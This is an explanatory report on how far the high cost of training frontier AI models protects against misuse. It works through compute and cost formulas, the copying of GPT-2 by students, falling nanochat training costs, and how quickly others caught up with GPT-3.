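# The cost of training frontier AI models as a barrier to misuse, and how far it has eroded

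## What it takes to train a frontier model, and why the cost was thought to protect

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Training one takes specialised chips, electricity, very large amounts of text, skilled staff and a great deal of money, and few organisations have all of these. Many researchers, companies and lawmakers have treated the expense as a safeguard against misuse. On this view, if a model that could help someone mount a cyberattack or design a biological weapon costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, criminals and terrorists cannot train one, and governments know which companies to supervise.

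The safeguard looks stronger or weaker depending on which training cost is measured. Frontier cost, the cost of training a model as good as the best available at the time, has risen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Fixed-capability cost, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, has fallen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own AI, roughly estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

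Someone planning an attack needs only a model good enough for the purpose, so the cost of reaching a given level of capability matters more directly for misuse than the cost of training a frontier model. Frontier cost matters mainly because it determines who reaches a new ability first.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large dataset. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks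 such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second.

The usual way of estimating training compute goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

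training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues left out some operations that grow with the length of the text the model handles at once, because these are a small share of the total in large models. The approximation holds up well for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Some newer models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, only the active parameters count in the calculation, as *UberWeb* (2026) explains in its own estimates.

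Developers keep buying more compute because it improves models predictably. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. With model size and data well chosen, loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much again. Anyone who wants to stay ahead by scale alone therefore has to keep multiplying their spending.

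### From operations to dollars

To turn FLOP into money, one divides by what a chip does in an hour and multiplies by the hourly price:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

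By the compute rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the number format normally used in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The run therefore needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $8.85 million.

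Two real models of this size, Apertus and Llama 3 70B, allow a check. A group of Swiss public institutions built Apertus on a national supercomputer, and the paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents it in unusual detail. Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3 70B in April 2024. The utilisation figures for both models come from the formula and the H100's peak speed.

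| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 40% | $8.85 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | about 6 million | about 32% | about $12 million |
| Llama 3 70B | at least 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 million | about 28% | $12.8 million |

So the example is somewhat optimistic, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The Apertus figure is itself low, because it excludes failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that a realistic run, including overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which is twice the example's figure.

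Utilisation varies a good deal with the hardware and the size of the job. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 per cent for a small run on 128 H100s. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training at two Chinese developers, partly because their H800 chips have slower memory and links between chips.

The rental price also changes, and sometimes it rises. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the worked example costs about $12 million. In late November 2026, The Information reported falling rental rates in *Nvidia Chip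 Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

Most individuals could not afford sums like these, but a university consortium, a mid-sized company or a government could. The leading developers spend far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure of all kinds at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

### What the figure leaves out

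The $8.85 million is a final-run cost, the cost of the one training run that produces the released model. It covers only pre-training, so post-training is an additional cost. Reinforcement learning uses chips especially inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, and chip utilisation is lower during that work.

The figure also excludes the work that comes before the final run. Developers run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, test ideas that fail and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the scale of this work by comparing OpenAI's 2024 spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per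 cent at Z.ai. A developer whose final run cost the example's $8.85 million would therefore spend about $39 million on research and development compute at MiniMax's ratio, or $92 million at OpenAI's, plus salaries.

A follower may not have to pay all of that. As Denain and Wu point out, if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. They expected followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and with three companies and wide margins of error they drew no firm conclusion. The cost of a final run greatly understates what a pioneer paid, but it may be fairly close to what a well-informed imitator would pay.

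Training a model takes skilled engineers as well as money. The engineers behind Apertus had to work around a fault in the chips' driver software that made performance unpredictable, and a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed their machines. A group with $12 million could not train a model without people who can diagnose problems like these.

### How abilities spread as costs fall

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, present a simple model of how falling costs affect the distribution of abilities. The model links money to performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance, or how much compute a dollar buys, determines how many operations a budget can fund. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given ability, determines the performance those operations produce. An investment of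 i dollars buys b = h(i) operations, which yield performance p = a(b), so p = a(h(i)). Both functions improve over time as engineers design better chips and researchers find better training methods.

Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something that can be measured directly, such as the error rate on a test set, and "capability" to mean what a model can do in the world, such as writing a working program. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

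The improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys more performance, for leaders as well as followers.

An image classifier shows how strong the access effect can be. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. The trends that Pilz and colleagues cite roughly account for the drop. The price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period. The compute needed for this level of accuracy halved about every nine months, a factor of about 40 over the same four years. Together these trends would reduce the cost by a factor of about 160, and the actual reduction was at least 200. Most of the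 saving came from better methods rather than cheaper chips, so a government that controlled only the supply of chips would not have prevented most of the decline. Language models are a different technology, however, and their training costs may not fall at the same rate.

Pilz and colleagues then follow three groups of actors through time. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, can make significant investments but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. Some "Capability X" requires a certain level of performance, and the story has four moments:

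- At t = 0 nobody can train a model with Capability X.
- At t = 1 efficiency has improved, and the large investor's budget is now enough. The other two groups also have better models than before, but not good enough.
- At t = 2 the secondary actor reaches X.
- At t = 3 an individual can afford it.

Heim and Pilz's shorter account of the model, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has by the time the secondary actor reaches Capability X.

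The richest developers can therefore keep or even widen their lead while everyone else gets steadily more dangerous models. Frontier cost alone does not show this spread. A lead helps against misuse only if the leader can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible in computer security, where a stronger model could find and fix vulnerabilities before a weaker one exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead can also shrink if a task has a performance ceiling beyond which extra compute adds nothing useful.

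The story rests on three simplifying assumptions, and in the extended version of the paper Pilz and colleagues drop them one by one.

They first assume that every actor's budget stays constant. In reality, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which lets them reach new capabilities sooner and widens the gap. The extra spending does not by itself make Capability X more expensive for those who come later.

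They also assume that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, but leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows other developers, who then learn of new methods only through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery.

The last assumption, which does the most to make cost look protective, is that actors can use only models they train themselves. But there are three ways to get a model's abilities without paying for its training. An actor can pay a small fee to query someone else's model over the internet, though the developer can refuse or monitor requests. An actor can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and the developer then has no such control. Finally, a capable intruder can steal a model's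 parameters.

### The argument in four premises

At least one AI developer treats cost as a possible barrier to misuse in its own risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under that policy, the company may consider "monetary costs" along with other barriers, such as access to laboratories. In a footnote, the company adds that as training gets cheaper, "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse of AI".

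Put in full, the argument that cost protects needs four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in models that are expensive to train.
2. Only a few identifiable organisations can pay for such models.
3. Others cannot get the same ability without paying a similar cost.
4. The cost stays high long enough for society to build defences.

Pilz and colleagues accept that most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that specialised biological models can be cheap to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could assist weapons work. A developer may also miss a dangerous ability during testing, and it may be discovered only after the model is widely available.

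Oversight is practical if only a few organisations can afford to train these models. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and a regulator can deal with a handful of companies more closely than with thousands of small groups. This premise is much safer for the cost of training a frontier model than for the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. The Apertus run shows this, since a publicly funded academic project trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Apertus was not a frontier model in 2025, and nobody suggests that it was dangerous, but too many organisations could already do the same for anyone to know them all.

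The claim that others must pay a similar cost is the most fragile, because one developer can make it false by releasing a model openly. When Meta released Llama 3, it noted, in a passage about carbon emissions, that open release spares others the cost of pre-training. This saves energy, but it also spares people with bad intentions the same cost.

High training costs can lengthen what Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period", the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious actors. How long they do so depends far more on how fast the cost falls than on how high it starts. Suppose an ability costs $100 million when it first appears, and an actor has $1 million. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, the actor has to wait a little over four years. If it falls to a tenth, the wait is two years. Raising the starting cost to $1 billion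 adds only about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. Both rates are hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any steady decline. The large sums that today's leaders spend are therefore weaker evidence of protection than they seem. The calculation also assumes that the actor has to train the model, and if someone publishes or steals the parameters, the critical period ends that day.

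This report tests these premises against ten cases, beginning with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019. Five cases concern how long a given ability stays expensive: GPT-2, GPT-3, DeepSeek's low-cost models, the free dataset FineWeb and research on falling compute needs. The spending of today's leaders concerns how few organisations can reach a new ability first. Imitation of Claude's outputs and the release of Kimi K3's parameters concern whether others have to pay. Training over the internet concerns whether those who train large models remain easy to identify. Laws and a proposed treaty that use compute or cost as a trigger depend on several of these premises.

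## GPT-2: a model withheld over misuse, then copied by students

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening on a familiar subject such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. It could do much worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

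OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists ways the company feared people would misuse GPT-2, such as automating impersonation and the writing of misleading news articles, abusive social media posts and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's parameters, the training code and the dataset, although AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time.

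OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish it. By withholding it, the company hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

A day later Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics chips a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 chips for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight chips for $7.34 an hour, so ten servers would cost about $50,000 for the month, and trial and error might double that. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. Small organisations could not spend $100,000, but he did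 not expect the expense to stop a foreign government that wanted to sway an election.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 and studied the effects of each before releasing the next. It had released a version with 124 million parameters in February, and it followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected research partners could study the larger versions before their public release.

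The ease of copying influenced this schedule. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model of similar ability. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version, and so had the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built Grover, a similar model. These decisions were voluntary, so a single group that disagreed could still publish a full-size copy.

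Meanwhile, the partners tested how much harm the model might do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its output out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model scored so little above the 774-million version that OpenAI became more inclined to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

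### Three tiers of malicious actor

OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorts potential malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources.

People with little skill and few resources discussed misusing GPT-2 on public forums after the announcement. OpenAI, which was monitoring these forums, attributed the discussion to press coverage. The posters showed a limited understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

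People with moderate programming skills could build a malicious product, such as a tool for generating web spam. OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or misuse.

The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model, but it could not observe them well. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

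A $50,000 training bill could matter mainly to the middle tier, such as spammers, who need to earn back what they spend on a model. The lowest tier lacks the skill to train one even with the money, and a state can easily pay. OpenAI's monitoring was also least informative about the top tier, which cost deters least, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about the most capable actors.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. It had described its method in a technical paper, the raw text for training was on the public web, and anyone with the money could rent chips. Motivated actors could therefore replicate the model even if OpenAI withheld it.

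### The copies from Munich and Brown

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he says he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. The expensive part was computing power, which Google provided free through a programme that lends its AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers. Leahy wrote that the programme asked him for no formal qualifications, and that his final machine was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used.

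He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking with people who responded, he decided to keep it private.

It also turned out to be a poor copy. With OpenAI's help, Leahy measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing at each step, so lower is better. In his *Addendum* he reports these results on three standard collections of text:

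| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy judged his model no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He had enough computing power and a design close to the published one, but OpenAI had not disclosed every training setting, and small differences in those settings ruined the result. Know-how was a separate barrier from computing power, though perhaps a weak one, since Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

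Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success that August. They had no experience in language modelling either, but they adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings, which probably spared them Leahy's problems. They rebuilt the dataset by following OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

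Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, close to Howard's estimate in February. Google donated the computing time for this project too, so both groups of students paid less than the market price. A university or start-up could often get such a donation, but a criminal gang might not.

The Brown group published the model for anyone to download. They argued that if two novices could build it, an overwhelming number of other people could too. They also argued that defenders needed large language models to detect text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought a staged release would not help much because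 the work was so easy to replicate, though she saw some value in the precedent.

The students also published their dataset, OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI's decision kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. Training one still cost around $50,000 at the end of that period, but once the Brown students had posted their parameters, nobody else had to pay that.

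### From $43,000 to $73

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, has since tracked how little it costs to train a model as good as GPT-2 from scratch. His free program nanochat trains small language models on a single machine with eight H100 chips. It evaluates them with CORE, which combines results from 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into one score. The original GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

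Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, gives the original run as 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour. On 29 January 2026, nanochat beat the GPT-2 score in 3.04 hours on a machine that rents for about $24 an hour:

2019: 32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

2026: 3.04 × $24 ≈ $73

The cost fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, an average fall of about 60 per cent a year. The new run took a fifty-fifth of the time, on hardware that cost about a tenth as much per hour. Karpathy credits faster chips, more efficient software, better training methods and better data.

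The record did not last long. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that the program's first version, from October 2025, needed about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2. nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents the improvements up to 9 March 2026. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a June summary of the project, lists a fastest time of 1.65 hours, set on 14 March. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 figure.

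| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 12 | about $290 | First version |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | Better model design and training method |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | Less precise arithmetic, larger batches of text |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by AI |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 | $40 | Further AI-assisted changes |

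The machine stayed the same throughout, so none of these savings came from cheaper chips. The saving on 4 March came mainly from switching to a free text dataset from Nvidia. An automated AI research system found all the improvements behind the 9 March record by experimenting on a smaller model, and they carried over to the larger one.

In a related contest that covers a longer period, entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of prediction error in the least time on eight H100s. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31 in under two years, again on the same hardware. The contest also helps explain why some people quote much lower prices for GPT-2 in earlier years. In 2024 the software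 developer Simon Willison put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. Forty-five minutes on this hardware costs about $18, so his figure fits the smallest version, not the one that OpenAI withheld.

The factor of 590 is approximate. Karpathy took the details of the original run from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page, and he applied a list price, which OpenAI may not have paid. Still, the estimates by Howard and the Brown students suggest that $43,000 is about right for an outsider in 2019. The modern price also varies. According to the *nanochat* project's own description, the two-hour run costs $48 at the normal rate but about $15 on spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount and can take back at any time.

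CORE is a noisy measure too. When Karpathy repeated the run of 4 March seven times with the same settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three scored below GPT-2. The tests also do not measure the ability to produce fluent, believable text in bulk, which was what worried OpenAI, so a model could match GPT-2 on CORE and still be better or worse at writing fake news.

The $73 covers only the final training run and excludes evaluation. It also leaves out the work of the many people who wrote the software, refined the methods and prepared the text. Karpathy could use that work for free, and so can anyone else, so someone repeating his run today would pay about the same.

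The yearly rate also may not hold for much larger models. The January run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about one seven-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Karpathy says talking to the resulting model is like talking to a kindergartener. METR warns that training at 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training at 100 billion or more. Estimates from larger models are a better guide to how fast their costs fall.

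The GPT-2 case is also little guide to what happens when the cost barrier around a truly dangerous ability falls. In November 2019, about two months after the Brown copy became public, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but said it could not be aware of every threat. Five years later, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, wrote an essay about the episode. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares forecasting AI's harms to trading on financial markets, where someone can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

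## GPT-3: how long a multimillion-dollar training run kept others out

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. OpenAI had eventually released all of GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3's parameters private. Customers sent text to the company's servers and paid for the output, so OpenAI could monitor them and cut off anyone who abused the model. Early applicants had to describe how they planned to use it, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for about eighteen months.

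Anyone who wanted such a model without OpenAI's supervision had to train one. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses a figure of $4.6 million for the training run. The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022) gives expert estimates of up to $27.6 million. The amount of computation is fairly well known, so the gap probably comes from different assumptions about chip prices and utilisation.

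### Who caught up, and when

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how quickly other organisations obtained models similar to GPT-3. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and recorded when each was finished, what it cost, how many people built it and what its developers published. Where the developers' papers gave no figures, he made estimates, many of them rough. He classed seven of the nine as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they learned to predict text, used their whole network for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

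DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, was the first to do better than GPT-3. Its model Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but DeepMind delayed publishing it by about nine months, apparently in part to slow the spread of a powerful model. Several others followed:

| Finished | Model | Developer | Compared with GPT-3 | Could outsiders get the parameters? |
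|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | Better | No |
| About June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | Similar | No |
| About July 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Better | No |
| About November 2021 | PaLM | Google | Better | No |
| January 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | Worse | Yes |
| January 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Similar | Researchers, on request |
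| July 2022 | BLOOM | Hugging Face and French state agencies, with many researchers | Similar | Yes |

Meta published OPT-175B, its attempt to copy GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. It reserved the full model for approved researchers and barred commercial use, although anyone could download versions with up to 30 billion parameters. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the full version. Anyone Meta would not approve had to wait about two more months for BLOOM.

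Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. No university, small company or amateur group had trained one alone. So for about two years, only a few identifiable organisations could make such a model, as the argument for cost as a safeguard requires. The period ended because two well-funded projects gave their models away. French agencies provided about $3.4 million worth of computing time for BLOOM, which an amateur group still could not have paid for.

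### What a copy cost

Cottier compared the original with Meta's copy. The ranges in the table are those he was 90 per cent confident in.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

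Meta took an estimated 78 days to produce its model. For an average project of this kind, Cottier estimated that salaries cost $1.7 million and collecting raw text cost $660,000, both small compared with the cost of computing.

Skill also affects that bill. An experienced team wastes less of the chips' time and runs fewer failed experiments, and a large laboratory owns its chips instead of renting them at full price. Cottier put these factors into a simple model:

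computing budget = list-price cost × K × D ÷ U

The list-price cost is the cost of running GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP on rented Nvidia A100 chips at their peak speed, about $0.82 million at Google's 2022 prices. U is utilisation. K is total computing divided by the computing in the final run, so it grows with every experiment and failure. D is the share of the list price that the developer pays.

A leading laboratory might achieve U = 0.5, K = 2 and D = 0.3, and would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips for a year might achieve U = 0.3, K = 5 and D = 0.63, and would need about $8.6 million for the same model.

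Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that with $2 million only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, about four people could have done it if they had a combined two years' full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters. He was 70 per cent confident in these conclusions and acknowledged that utilisation does not rise as neatly with experience as he assumed in his model. If he is right, money can replace a good deal of expertise, so a rich organisation without a famous laboratory could have replicated GPT-3, but four capable engineers would have needed a sponsor.

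### Why the price fell

Better chips account for much of the sevenfold difference between GPT-3's final run and Meta's. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used the newer A100. The A100 has two and a half times the peak speed and, in its larger version, more than twice the memory. By 2022 the two chips rented for similar prices. Cottier estimated that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient for this work.

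Developers could also reuse one another's work. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large model across many chips, and Microsoft had published a similar tool called DeepSpeed. Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the BLOOM team all used them. OpenAI's paper also listed the settings for GPT-3's training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and finding good settings by trial and error takes a lot of computing. Cottier estimated that publishing them saved an imitator about 8 per cent of the total computing cost. He used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the release of tools, data and smaller models makes it easier to build a large model that nobody has released.

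Another saving came too late for Meta. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text.

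GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a parameter penalty of about 0.06 and a text penalty of about 0.25. OpenAI would therefore have gained far more from extra text than from extra parameters. Cottier used the formula to find the model that would reach the same predicted loss with the least training compute. It has 15 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, with penalties of 0.14 and 0.17. Training it would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what GPT-3 took. A smaller model is also easier to train and cheaper to run.

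MosaicML, a start-up, used this finding to advertise its training services. In September 2022 it polled people on Twitter and LinkedIn, and about 80 per cent thought that a model of GPT-3's quality would cost more than $500,000 to train. Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, put the price at about $450,000, a tenth of the usual estimate of $4.6 million. They proposed training a model with 30 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens, which would take 65 per cent less computing than GPT-3. They had not yet finished training this model. They had measured only the speed and cost of training, and predicted the model's quality from DeepMind's formula.

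MosaicML released a finished model of that size, MPT-30B, in June 2023. It beat GPT-3 on six of nine measures, according to *MPT-30B* by Databricks, which later bought MosaicML. Training it on 1.05 trillion tokens took 1.89 × 10^23 FLOP, about 70 per cent more than the 2022 plan. MosaicML's chief executive, Naveen Rao, gave the cost as $700,000 in VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*. That was about 50 per cent more than the advertised price, but less than a sixth of $4.6 million.

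The same run would be cheaper now. It would take about 152,000 chip-hours on H100 chips at 35 per cent utilisation, roughly what MosaicML achieved. At the $5 an hour that MosaicML charged in 2023, it would cost $760,000, close to Rao's figure. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, it would cost about $416,000.

This figure is probably too high for a model of GPT-3's quality today, because it assumes that training methods have not improved since 2023. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that the cost of training a GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If Rao's $700,000 had fallen at the same rate, the cost would now be about $30,000. The true cost may well lie between the two, but the lower figure extrapolates from a much smaller model. Few people have a reason to test this by training such a model, since they can download far better ones for free.

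### What kept others out besides money

DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3 and Google took about 18, even though both already had the money, engineers, text and chips they needed. Cottier thinks neither fully appreciated how useful large language models would be, or how predictably they improve with size. In the cases he studied, publicity about GPT-3 sped up imitation more than free computing or free software did. The 23 months before Meta's release therefore partly reflect how long others took to decide that a copy was worth making.

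EleutherAI had wanted to copy GPT-3 from the start. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student whose copy of GPT-2 had turned out badly. Its volunteers worked on the training software for more than a year, mostly part-time, and assembled a free dataset of 825 gigabytes called the Pile. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then lent them 96 A100 chips, compared with the 992 that Meta used.

GPT-NeoX-20B (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), a model trained by volunteers, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The volunteers could not afford to search for the best training settings, so they estimated them from those OpenAI had published for two other model sizes. They also found a programming mistake in the model's design when training had gone too far to restart, and with only one chance at a large run, they could not correct it. Small experiments later suggested that the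 mistake did no harm.

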